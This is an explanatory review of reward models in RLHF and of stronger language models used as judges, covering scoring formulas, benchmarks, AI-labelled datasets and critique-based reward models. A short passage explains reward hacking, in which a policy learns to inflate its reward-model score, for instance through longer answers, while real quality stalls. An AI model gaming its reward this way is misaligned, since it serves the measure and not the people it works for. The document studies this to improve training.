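# Stronger language models as judges for reward models, and how to do without them

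## Reward models, and four places where a stronger model can act as judge

A reward model scores or compares a language model's answers so that training can favour the better ones. Developers need one because most of what they want from a chatbot (helpfulness, honesty, keeping to the question) cannot be checked by a formula, and because people cannot read every answer that a training run produces. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a limited number of answers, the developer fits a reward model to their choices, and the reward model then judges answers in their place during training. The language model being trained is called the policy.

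Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, and on hard questions they are often wrong. Many developers therefore use another language model, usually a stronger one, for part of the judging.

### From preference pairs to scores

The standard kind of reward model rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. A Bradley-Terry reward model gives each answer one number, r. The formula turns the numbers of two answers, A and B, into the probability that A is the preferred one:

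P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give 50%, and the probability climbs towards 100% as A pulls ahead. In the form that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, treat as canonical, training then minimises a loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −ln P(preferred answer over rejected answer)

If the preferred answer in a pair scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the gap is 1.5, and the model gives the preferred answer a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 0.82. The loss is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20. If the label were reversed, the probability would be only 0.18 and the loss about 1.70. During training, the strength of a pair's effect on the gap between its scores equals one minus the probability that the model gave to the preferred answer. That is 0.18 for the original label and 0.82 for the reversed one. Labels to which the model gave a low probability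 therefore have the most effect, which is desirable if they are right, but a wrong label on an easy pair has just as strong an effect.

Adding ten points to both answers' scores doesn't change the comparison, since 12.0 and 10.5 are as far apart as 2.0 and 0.5. The added constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that no amount of preference data can determine which of these equivalent versions training will produce. Scores can therefore be compared only between answers to the same prompt, and a 3 for a poem and a 1 for a proof don't show which is better.

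### From scores to a trained policy

During reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers to prompts, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the answers' average score minus a penalty. The penalty is a constant times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities for its possible answers have moved from those of a fixed reference model.

One common algorithm samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's score with the average score of the others. Suppose four answers score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5. The best one beats the average of the other three (0.33) by 1.67, so the update makes answers like it more probable. The worst falls 1.67 below the average of the others, so answers like it become less probable. Any constant added to all four scores cancels out too, so the algorithm needs only the differences between scores.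 Xu and colleagues use this to train with a judge that can only name the better of two answers. They convert each verdict into a large positive or negative difference, and a tie into zero.

Training a policy this way can lead to over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while quality by an independent measure stalls or falls. For example, a reward model may give longer answers higher scores because longer answers won more often in its training pairs. Among four equally good answers, the update then favours the longest, so the next batch is a little longer. After many rounds, the policy writes answers unlike any in the original pairs, and the reward model's scores are least reliable for such answers. The drift penalty slows this process but doesn't correct the faulty scores. A more accurate scorer would remove some of the cause.

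### Three designs and the price of a verdict

The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) sorts reward models by their output. A scalar reward model, the usual Bradley-Terry kind, is a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. It needs only one forward pass (one run of the prompt and answer through the network) and generates no text.

A generative reward model gives its verdict as text, often after a written critique of the answer or some reasoning. Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token takes another pass through the model, so a verdict with five hundred tokens of reasoning needs about five hundred passes in sequence. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes one such judge, with 26 billion parameters, trained to output two helpfulness scores and a forced ranking. In training,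 it gained 4 points for ranking the right answer first and lost 8 for a verdict that a program could not parse. Wu also describes semi-scalar models, which have separate outputs for a number and a critique.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to compare or score answers, without being trained for that task. It works like a generative reward model and costs as much to run as the underlying model. An external judge is one that someone other than the reward model's developer trained, and that the developer downloads or uses through a paid interface.

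A judge that gives only a short verdict is still slower than a scalar model of the same size. Nandakishore (2026), in *CLM-as-a-Judge*, timed both on one Apple computer. The 8-billion-parameter scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2 took 230 to 558 milliseconds per test item, depending on the test, while the similarly sized Qwen3-8B, prompted for a one-line verdict without reasoning, took 746 to 1,058 milliseconds. The difference is greater with a large reasoning model. Xu and colleagues' own small reward model took 107 seconds on the 2,985 pairs of one test, while DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took 1,113 seconds to judge every pair on a remote service.

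Comparing answers two at a time adds computation. Ranking four answers takes four scalar scores but six pairwise comparisons, or twelve if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Checking both orders matters because the order can change the verdict. In Nandakishore's tests, Qwen3-8B changed its verdict on 22% of items when the two answers swapped places, while the scalar model, which reads each answer alone, did so on 0.2%.

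### Where an external judge can enter

Training can use an external judge at four points between the first preference pair and the finished policy. These points differ in how often the judge must be run and how directly its judgments affect the policy.

A stronger model can label training pairs. It compares the answers in each pair, and its choices replace or supplement human ones. The developer then trains an ordinary scalar reward model on the labeled pairs. Wu traces the practice to reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model takes over the annotator's role. The judge needs to label each pair only once, and the finished reward model takes no more compute to run than any other scalar model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a large-scale version in which human annotators guide LLM judges through 40 million pairs.

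The stronger model can write critiques for the reward model to train on. The reward model learns to imitate these critiques, so it learns from the stronger model's reasons as well as its choices. This is a form of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The stronger model is again used only before the policy's training begins, but the resulting reward model writes text, so it is slower to run.

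A stronger model can score answers during training. The policy produces new answers at every step, and the judge compares them. This is the most expensive arrangement because the judge has to be run throughout training. But the judge always compares the policy's current answers, whereas a fixed set of pairs becomes outdated as the policy changes. Xu and colleagues cut the cost by using their reward model for most comparisons and sending DeepSeek-R1 only those on which the reward model is uncertain.

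A stronger model can also evaluate the finished policy. Popular chatbot tests such as Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench use a strong language model to grade open-ended answers. A judge used this way doesn't change the policy's parameters, but it does influence which policy the developer keeps. Xu and colleagues also used a judge during training, where DeepSeek-R1 scored answers, and then reported their gains on those three tests. If language-model judges share a bias toward some style, that bias could increase the measured gain without the answers getting better.

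### How researchers test a reward model

The basic measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs on which a judge or reward model picks the answer labelled better. Random guessing gives 50%. A scalar reward model's pick is the answer it scores higher, whether the gap is a hundredth of a point or ten points.

*RewardBench* (2024) introduced the first widely used test of this kind. Each item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, for instance a working program and a version with a bug. The categories are chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. The test is now dated. Nandakishore measured 97.6% for Skywork-Reward-V2, and some earlier high scores were partly due to leakage. The makers of the first Skywork series later removed 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with RewardBench's prompts, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026).

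A subtler problem is that test makers often took the better answer from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could do well by recognising the strong model's style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) removed that clue by having GPT-4o write both answers for most items. In one item, the correct answer explains that the Schrödinger's cat thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition. One wrong answer is identical except that it says "entanglement" instead of "superposition". Another makes the same mistake and adds a closing clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics. One reward model gave the correct answer 4.48, barely above the 4.47 it gave the first wrong answer, and gave the longer wrong answer the highest score, 4.66.

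RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts, each with a right and a wrong answer in three styles (concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings and other formatting). Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt, or 11,943 in all. The three comparisons in which both answers share a style make up the normal level. The right answer is more elaborate in the three easy comparisons, and the wrong answer is more elaborate in the three hard ones. Liu and colleagues average the results over chat, code, mathematics and safety.

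Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench*, a benchmark for judges, from difficult questions with checkable solutions. They sampled several answers to each question from GPT-4o and kept the questions it had answered correctly at least once and incorrectly at least once. The 350 resulting pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. A judge sees each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as an error. This rule is stricter on judges than on scalar models, because a judge that guessed each time would be right in both orders on only a quarter of the pairs, while a scalar model that guessed would be right on half.

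RewardBench 2 offers four answers instead of two, only one of them right, which lowers the guessing score to 25%. Malik and colleagues built it from 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users, in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (keeping to the question) and ties. An instruction-following prompt may ask for an answer without the letter u. The ties domain has questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", where a good reward model should score all the correct colours close together and well above the wrong ones. Some labels still depended on language models, since an answer counted as factually accurate or inaccurate only if two LLM judges agreed. More specialised tests have followed, and *LegalRewardBench* (2026) lists some for images, retrieval, agents and law.

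All these tests measure a reward model's accuracy on fixed answers, which is not the same as its usefulness in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, RewardBench scores correlate negatively with the quality of the policies trained with those models.

### Below chance on the hard cases

The most influential evidence for stronger judges comes from RM-Bench's hard level. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a Bradley-Terry model, had the best average among the nearly 40 reward models Liu and colleagues tested. It scored 89.0% on the easy level, 74.7% on the normal level and 46.6% on the hard level, with only 28.4% on hard mathematics. On those mathematics pairs it was systematically choosing the wrong answer, and reversing its verdicts would have been right 72% of the time. Liu and colleagues concluded that many reward models were closer to models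 of style preference. In 2025 Xu and colleagues compared the 46.6% with the 78.9% that DeepSeek-R1 scored on the same level without any training as a judge. On the easy level, DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.0%, only five points above the Skywork model.

The comparison somewhat favors the judge, because DeepSeek-R1 saw both answers side by side, which makes a single changed word easier to spot, while the Skywork model scored each answer separately. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* cautions that pairwise and scalar results on RM-Bench are not directly comparable. But seeing both answers cannot explain much of the 32-point gap, because the small reward model that Xu and colleagues trained also read both at once and scored 44.9%.

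Reasoning explains more of the difference in accuracy. On JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 70.6% to 76.6% to 80.9% as they raised its reasoning effort, while the scalar models they tried scored between 59% and 64%. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) shows the same effect in one small reward model, which rose from 77.7% to 84.5% on RM-Bench when it could reason at length on some items instead of answering at once.

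By late 2026, the 46.6% figure was out of date for Bradley-Terry models. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces figures showing that the newer Skywork-Reward-V2, built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama, scores 86.5% on the hard level, and that a variant trained on the full 40 million pairs scores 93.5%. Both are above DeepSeek-R1. The formula had not changed, so the earlier low score must have been due largely to the training pairs. A 9-billion-parameter model trained for *Patterning in Practice* on the older Skywork pairs also scored only 42.4%. These results don't show that Bradley-Terry models caught up unaided, because LLM judges helped curate the new pairs.

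Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-RM*, collected overall scores for all three designs, some of them from the models' developers and some from their own runs:

| Model | Design | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| RRM-32B | generative reward model | 70.1 | 85.4 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | prompted judge | 81.1 | 89.8 | 80.8 |
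| GPT-4o | prompted judge | 64.9 | 73.1 | 59.8 |

A scalar model of 8 billion parameters thus beats or nearly ties a recent judge more than three times its size. Nandakishore's independent run found wider margins, with 92.3% on RM-Bench against 72.6% for the judge Qwen3-32B, but that judge was limited to 64 tokens per reply. Neither comparison includes the strongest judges of late 2026.

The averages also don't show where a judge still helps. On RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues found that the Skywork model averaged 84.1% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a prompted judge, averaged 79.5%. Gemini led in mathematics, by 89.8% to 77.6%. Its lower average came from other categories, especially focus, where it scored 80.5% to Skywork's 98.4%.

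The scalar model is weak at following exact instructions. It got 66.3% on that part of RewardBench 2, ahead of Gemini's 61.9%, but *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports 81.9% for a judge with learned scoring criteria. IF-RewardBench, which tests only instruction following, measures how well a model's ranking of several answers matches the correct one, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. Chen and colleagues list 0.133 for the Skywork model, 0.411 for a prompted Qwen3.5-27B and 0.513 for Gemini-3-Flash. RRM-32B, which writes out its reasoning and has four times the Skywork model's parameters, got 0.072.

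## UltraFeedback: reward models trained on GPT-4's labels

In 2022 Anthropic had a language model label preference pairs for harmlessness. A year later, a group centred on Tsinghua University used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to do the same for general chat, and released the labels publicly.

### Constitutional AI's preference model

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a chatbot to avoid harmful answers without human labels of harm. The chatbot wrote two answers to a prompt meant to provoke a harmful reply. A second language model received the conversation, the two answers as options (A) and (B), and one of 16 principles picked at random, such as choosing the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The label was the probability the second model gave to replying (A) rather than (B). Bai and colleagues then trained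 a preference model, their name for a reward model, on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

Labels of this kind record how confident the labelling model is. If the label is 0.6 instead of 1, the Bradley-Terry loss becomes −0.6 ln P − 0.4 ln(1 − P). This is lowest when P is 0.6, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.4. With a label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training keeps widening it. Bai and colleagues got much better results from these soft labels than from zeros and ones. When the labelling model reasoned first, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, so the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%. Without this limit, the trained chatbots gave more extreme answers. Training for too long also caused over-optimisation, and the chatbots gave harsh replies to hostile prompts or stock reassurances such as "you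 are valid, valued, and cared for".

Crowdworkers who compared the chatbots found those trained on AI labels less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than those trained on human labels. The comparison was not quite fair, because the crowdworkers had different instructions from the people who supplied the human labels. Those people only had to pick the less harmful answer, and they often rewarded evasive ones. The crowdworkers were told to prefer answers that explained the chatbot's objections, so the chatbots trained on human labels had learned an outdated goal. This problem is also an argument for AI labels, since a developer can change the goal by rewriting a principle and running the labelling model again.

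### How GPT-4's scores became preference pairs

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts from six public sources for the *UltraFeedback* dataset. About 20,000 came from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. Others test whether a model repeats common falsehoods or accepts a question's false premise.

For each prompt, Cui and colleagues drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from the small Alpaca-7B to GPT-4. This produced 255,864 answers across all prompts. The pool included several sizes of the same model families, so that the same writing style would appear in both good and bad answers and a reward model could not use style as a shortcut.

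GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on four aspects: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty (whether the confidence expressed in the answer matches the model's knowledge) and helpfulness. It received a written description of each score along with all four answers to a prompt, and gave a reason for each score it assigned. In a separate request for each answer, it wrote a critique with suggestions for improvement and gave an overall score.

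Cui and colleagues made preference pairs by averaging each answer's four aspect scores and labelling the answer with the higher average as better. Suppose one answer gets 5, 4, 4 and 5, in the order above, and another gets 3, 5, 5 and 4. The first is labelled better because it averages 4.5 and the second 4.25, although GPT-4 rated the second more truthful and more honest. Four answers per prompt make six possible pairs, or about 384,000 across the dataset. The dataset has 340,025 pairs, probably because tied averages give no label.

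Cui and colleagues also subtracted a margin of up to 1 from the gap between the reward model's two scores before computing the loss, using larger margins for pairs that GPT-4 had scored further apart. With a margin of 1, a gap of 1.5 points counts as 0.5 and the loss rises from 0.20 to 0.47, so training pushes the reward model's scores further apart.

Ratings don't always give the same label as a direct comparison. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that ratings and rankings of the same answers disagreed on 60% of comparisons, for both human and AI annotators. Scoring the answers side by side may reduce this disagreement. When Cui and colleagues instead trained the reward model on overall scores that GPT-4 had given to one answer at a time, its accuracy on one test fell from 65.2% to 62.0%. But this also replaced separate scores for four aspects with a single number, so the result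 doesn't show which change lowered the accuracy.

### How well the reward model predicted human choices

The reward model, UltraRM, is a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. Cui and colleagues trained one version on GPT-4's labels alone and another on a mixture of 749,702 pairs, 45% of them from UltraFeedback and the rest from three datasets of human preferences. They measured pairwise accuracy on four sets of human choices:

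| Reward model | Anthropic Helpful | WebGPT | OpenAI summaries | Stanford SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziya, 7B (earlier open model) | 61.4 | 61.8 | 60.3 | 57.0 |
| UltraRM, GPT-4 labels only | 66.7 | 65.1 | 66.8 | 68.4 |
| UltraRM, mixture | 71.0 | 65.2 | 74.0 | 73.7 |
| Meta's unreleased 70B model | 72.0 | – | 75.5 | 80.0 |

WebGPT is the most informative of the four tests, because neither version of UltraRM was trained on any of that dataset. Adding human-labelled pairs to the GPT-4-labelled data raised the WebGPT score by only 0.1 points. It raised scores on the other three tests by four to seven points, but each of those tests came from the same source as part of the added data.

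People disagree about these answers too, so an accuracy around 70% is less low than it looks. Cui and colleagues asked three students to judge 400 pairs as a win, a tie or a loss, where guessing would give 33% agreement. GPT-4 agreed with each student 59.7% of the time on average, and any two students agreed 55% to 58% of the time.

UltraRM also improved a chatbot, UltraLM-13B. On the AlpacaEval test, UltraLM's answers beat an older OpenAI model's 76.5% of the time when it gave one answer per prompt, and 91.5% of the time when UltraRM picked the best of 16. Reinforcement learning with UltraRM as the reward model raised UltraLM's average win rate on three chat tests from 52.9% to 69.7%.

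GPT-4 graded all of these contests, so the same model had labelled the training data and judged the outcome. On a sample of 266 comparisons, human judges gave the trained chatbot an average win rate of 64.3%, close to the 67.3% GPT-4 gave it. The averages are close partly because the two sets of judgments differed in opposite directions on individual tests. On one of the three tests, the chatbot's win rate was 68.1% according to the human judges and 57.1% according to GPT-4. On another, it was 46.3% according to the human judges and 61.0% according to GPT-4.

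### AI labels against human labels

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats AI labelling as replacing people's choice probabilities with the AI labeller's. The important questions are then how closely the labeller's choices match people's and how the mismatch affects later training. UltraFeedback could not settle the second question because it had no human labels for the same pairs.

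Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used both human and AI labels. They took datasets in which people had compared chatbot replies or summaries of Reddit posts, and had Google's PaLM 2 Large label the same pairs. They showed it each pair in both orders and averaged the two results. They then trained one reward model on the human labels and one on the AI labels, both from PaLM 2 Extra-Small, and used each to train a policy of that size. Human raters judged the finished policies.

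AI and human labels worked about equally well for summaries and helpful dialogue. Raters preferred the summaries of the policy trained on AI labels to those of the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the policy trained on human labels. Both policies had learned to write longer summaries, which raters tend to like, and adjusting for length reduced these win rates to 59% and 61%. For helpful dialogue, the win rates were 63% with AI labels and 64% with human labels. AI labels did better for harmless dialogue, where raters judged 88% of the replies harmless, compared with 76% with human labels and 64% for the starting model.

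These results came from less accurate reward models. On held-out human choices between summaries, the reward model trained on AI labels scored 74.2% and the one trained on human labels scored 79.3%. The gap was wider for helpful dialogue, at 67.8% to 76.0%. Part of the advantage of human labels comes from the test labels being made by the same pool of people as the human training labels. Combining both kinds of label for summaries did not improve on human labels alone.

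The larger labeller agreed with people more often. PaLM 2 Large matched the human label on 78.0% of summary pairs, about as often as human annotators match each other (73% to 77%). PaLM 2 Extra-Small matched it on 62.7%, and on 56% of pairs it picked the same position after the answers were swapped. Even so, a policy trained with the small model's labels beat the starting model 68% of the time, not significantly worse than the 71% with the large model's labels.

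Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06, at GPT-4's 2023 prices, and a human label $0.67. At those rates, labeling the roughly 92,000 comparisons in the summary dataset would cost about $5,500 with AI and $62,000 with humans.

### Labels or answers to imitate

A developer can also have a strong model write answers and train the policy to imitate them, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Developers trained many open chatbots of 2023 first on GPT-3.5's answers and then on GPT-4's preference labels. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) suspected that GPT-4's labels were making up for the weakness of GPT-3.5's answers.

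Sharma and colleagues compared two ways of training several open base models on about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT. In one, the policy imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts and then learned from GPT-4's preference labels on the other 90%. In the other, the policy imitated GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. For the preference stage, they used direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the labelled pairs of answers without fitting a separate reward model.

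Imitating GPT-3.5 and then training on GPT-4's labels beat imitating GPT-3.5 alone, often by more than ten points of win rate. But imitating GPT-4 alone did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the labels, the labels added little or nothing. The pattern was similar when Claude replaced GPT-4. These results are surprising because the evaluation favoured training on the labels. The model that labelled the training pairs also judged the finished policies, using the same prompt.

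Sharma and colleagues illustrate a likely reason with a simulation of 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers centre on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. A student that learns from correctly labelled pairs of its own answers improves, but it stays behind one that copies the teacher, because its pairs contain no very good answers to reward. They add that learning from labels could overtake imitation if the student sometimes produced better answers than the teacher.

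The result applies to UltraFeedback's chatbot experiment. UltraLM had been trained on UltraChat, which Sharma and colleagues list among the datasets generated by GPT-3.5, so imitating GPT-4's answers might have produced some of UltraLM's 16.8-point gain. The result doesn't affect UltraRM's accuracy in predicting human choices, because that test involves no policy. A labeller can also be useful without being stronger than the policy. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, PaLM 2 Extra-Small scored the answers of a policy that had started as an exact copy of it, and human raters preferred the trained version to the original 66% of the time.

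### Labels from programs that a language model wrote

Labelling with GPT-4 is cheap compared with human labelling, but every pair still adds to the cost. In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) instead have a language model write judging programs, which then label the pairs on an ordinary computer.

Huang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 one of ten criteria, such as relevance, readability or density of evidence, along with ten example pairs and their correct labels. Claude then wrote a short Python function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. A function for logical coherence might measure how much the vocabulary shifts from one part of the answer to the next and deduct points if the text breaks off. Huang and colleagues tested 80 of these programs, each on 500 labelled pairs, dropped those that did worse than guessing and kept the best of the rest. This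 left 8 programs for the Prometheus dataset and 21 for JudgeLM. Each program votes on which answer is better, but abstains when its scores for the two answers are too close. A statistical model estimates each program's reliability from how often it agrees with the others and weights its vote by that estimate.

To test the labels, Huang and colleagues took 20,000 pairs from each dataset, which already had GPT-4's labels, and relabelled them with the programs. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on each set of labels with the Bradley-Terry loss:

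| Training pairs | Labels from | Labelling cost | Accuracy on GPT-4's labels | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | GPT-4 | $363.97 | 97.2 | 52.2 |
| Prometheus | programs | $7.21 | 92.2 | 55.8 |
| JudgeLM | GPT-4 | $296.37 | 90.2 | 57.5 |
| JudgeLM | programs | $6.49 | 82.8 | 61.6 |

The programs' labels were 45 to 50 times cheaper than GPT-4's and led to RewardBench scores 3.60 points higher on Prometheus and 4.05 points higher on JudgeLM. The accuracy column favours GPT-4 because it measures agreement with GPT-4's labels on new pairs.

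All four reward models score close to guessing on RewardBench and far below Skywork-Reward-V2's 97.6%, so the gains are less impressive than they look. On the hard chat category, the Prometheus model trained on the programs' labels scored 30.0%, well below guessing and below the 38.8% of the model trained on GPT-4's labels. With JudgeLM, most of the gain in reasoning came from a single set of mathematics questions, and both models scored just under 50% on code. The experiment shows that the programs' cheap labels can train a small reward model about as well as GPT-4's labels from these two datasets, but not that either kind of label would produce a good one.

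The programs also depend on language models. Claude wrote them, and GPT-4 labelled the example pairs and the 500 test pairs. Programs written by the older GPT-4o matched GPT-4's labels on 72.8% of JudgeLM pairs, compared with 81.1% for Claude's. Fitting the voting weights on only 5% of the labelled pairs changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the number of labels matters less than the choice of model.

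### What one round of labelling buys, and what it fixes in place

A developer can train any number of reward models on the same labels without paying for more. If the developer publishes the labels, others can use them without paying for labelling, as far as the labeller's licence allows training on its outputs. Because UltraFeedback keeps GPT-4's four scores separate, a developer who cares most about truthfulness can give that score more weight and derive new pairs from the existing labels.

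Adding a fifth aspect would require paying a labeller to reread a quarter of a million answers. Cui and colleagues limited the dataset to single-turn conversations and did not deliberately include any about safety, so a reward model for multi-turn conversations or safety needs other data. The answers come from 2023 models, which write quite differently from a current policy. GPT-4's biases, which may include a bias toward long answers, also remain in the labels.

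Lee and colleagues compared two ways of using PaLM 2 Extra-Small to judge summaries. In one, it labelled pairs in advance to train a reward model. In the other, it scored each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. Raters preferred the policy trained with live scores 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length. Lee and colleagues suggest that the reward model lost information when it learned from the labels, and that it became outdated as the policy's answers changed. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

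Programs are easier to revise than a finished set of labels. Huang and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, remove the points that some programs gave for bullets, numbered lists and headings. Adding decorative formatting to one of two equally good answers changed the verdict in 23% of cases before the edit and 14% after it. But the decorated answer won slightly more often after the edit, 53% of the time compared with 49% before. Rerunning the edited programs over a whole dataset needs no further calls to a language model, but a reward model already trained on the old verdicts has to be retrained.

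## Critique-out-Loud: reward models taught with a larger model's critiques

A preference label shows which answer was preferred but not why. GPT-4 scored and critiqued every answer in UltraFeedback, but Cui and colleagues trained UltraRM only on the scores. Two other groups used critiques as well. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) had an outside model critique every answer and added the critiques to the reward model's input. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) taught the reward model to write the critiques itself, so they needed the outside model only for training.

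### Learning to write a critique before scoring

A Critique-out-Loud (CLoud) reward model is a language model with two output layers. One predicts the next token, and the other outputs a single number. The model reads a prompt and one answer, writes a critique of the answer, and then computes a score from all three. Each answer still gets one score, so the Bradley-Terry formula applies as before.

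Ankner and colleagues took their prompts from UltraFeedback and from UltraInteract, a collection of reasoning problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two answers to each prompt, and the much larger Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct chose the better one. The 405B model then critiqued each answer separately. Its instructions asked for a detailed analysis of the good and bad parts, without a numerical score. Training had three stages:

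1. The future reward model learned to imitate the 405B model's critiques.
2. It then wrote its own critique of every answer in the training set, and these replaced the 405B model's critiques.
3. Ankner and colleagues added the scoring layer and trained the whole model on the new critiques with a joint loss.

For one preference pair, the joint loss is:

loss = −ln P(preferred answer over rejected answer) − λ × [ln p(c⁺) + ln p(c⁻)]

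P is the Bradley-Terry probability, now based on scores that depend on the critiques. The critiques of the preferred and rejected answers are c⁺ and c⁻, and p is the probability the model assigns to each critique, token by token. The constant λ sets the weight given to critique writing. Ankner and colleagues tried 0.75, 1 and 1.25, and found that 1.25 worked best for their 8-billion-parameter model and 0.75 for their 70-billion-parameter one.

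The critique term preserves the model's ability to write critiques and stops it from overfitting to the scores. In the third stage the model learns to imitate critiques it wrote itself, so at first the term has almost no effect on average. Once training on the scores begins to change how the model writes, the term counteracts that change.

One of Ankner and colleagues' examples asks for the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal. The correct answer is −2, and the rejected answer gave −1 after an algebra mistake. The 8B model's critique of the rejected answer didn't mention the mistake and accepted −1 as valid. The scoring layer still scored the correct answer higher, at 0.0027 against −0.0149, but the gap is tiny. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it gives only a 50.4% probability that the correct answer is preferred. The critique therefore doesn't always explain the score,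 even though the score depends on it.

### Results against a plain Bradley-Terry model

The baseline was an ordinary scalar reward model built on the same Llama 3 model and trained on the same pairs. Both designs therefore learned from the 405B model's choices, but only CLoud learned from its critiques. Ankner and colleagues measured pairwise accuracy on RewardBench and best-of-n performance, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote up to 16 answers to each of Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, and the 405B model compared the chosen answer with one from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

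| Comparison | Measure | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLoud against the plain model | RewardBench accuracy | +4.65 | +5.84 |
| CLoud against the plain model | best-of-16 win rate | +1.84 | +0.89 |
| Training on the teacher's critiques instead of its own | RewardBench accuracy | −5.60 | −3.03 |
| Training on the teacher's critiques instead of its own | best-of-16 win rate | −3.31 | −1.56 |
| Averaging scores over up to 16 critiques | RewardBench reasoning accuracy | up to +0.70 | up to +0.49 |

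CLoud beat the plain model in all four RewardBench categories at both sizes. In chat and safety, the 8B CLoud model even beat the plain 70B model. The best-of-16 gains were much smaller. The same 405B model labelled the pairs, wrote the critiques and judged the result. Neither Ankner and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues trained a policy with their reward models, so these results don't show whether the gains would persist after reinforcement learning.

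The second stage of training was essential. When the scoring layer learned from the 405B model's critiques instead of the reward model's own, the 8B model scored about one point below the plain model on RewardBench, and the 70B model kept about half its gain. On best-of-16, both sizes did worse than the plain model. A scoring layer trained this way learns to score from expert critiques, but in use it gets the reward model's weaker ones.

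Because the model samples its critiques, it can also critique an answer several times and average the scores. Averaging helped only in the reasoning category, and it didn't improve best-of-n performance. Within reasoning, the gain was steady only for answers of one or two sentences. For longer answers, accuracy began to fall after eight critiques.

In the published examples, a CLoud model writes several hundred words about each answer, so it is slower than a scalar model. But it judges each answer separately, which avoids the extra comparisons that a pairwise judge needs.

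### Ye and colleagues' simpler version

Ye and colleagues, most of them at Cohere, published their study three months before CLoud. They had an outside model write a one-paragraph critique of each answer, appended the critique to the answer, and trained an ordinary scalar reward model on the result. The reward model was not trained to write critiques, so the outside model also had to critique every answer in the tests. This avoids the mismatch that hurt CLoud when it was trained on the teacher's critiques, because the same model writes the critiques in training and in use. But the developer has to keep calling the outside model for as long as the reward model is in use.

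The training set was small, with about 5,000 human-labelled pairs. Ye and colleagues tried six critics with reward models built on three starting models. LLaMA2-7B and Command-35B were base models, which had learned only to predict text. Command R was a finished chatbot made from Command-35B, and its training had included a large amount of preference data. The table shows RewardBench accuracy for three of the critics, with the simple average of the four categories in the last column:

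| Starting model | Critic | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | none | 20.1 | 64.3 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 49.7 |
| | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 56.7 | 49.3 | 38.8 | 43.1 | 47.0 |
| | Command R+ (103B) | 19.3 | 69.5 | 60.3 | 69.9 | 54.7 |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | 24.5 | 70.0 | 62.7 | 75.0 | 58.0 |
| Command-35B | none | 24.9 | 69.3 | 60.0 | 71.8 | 56.5 |
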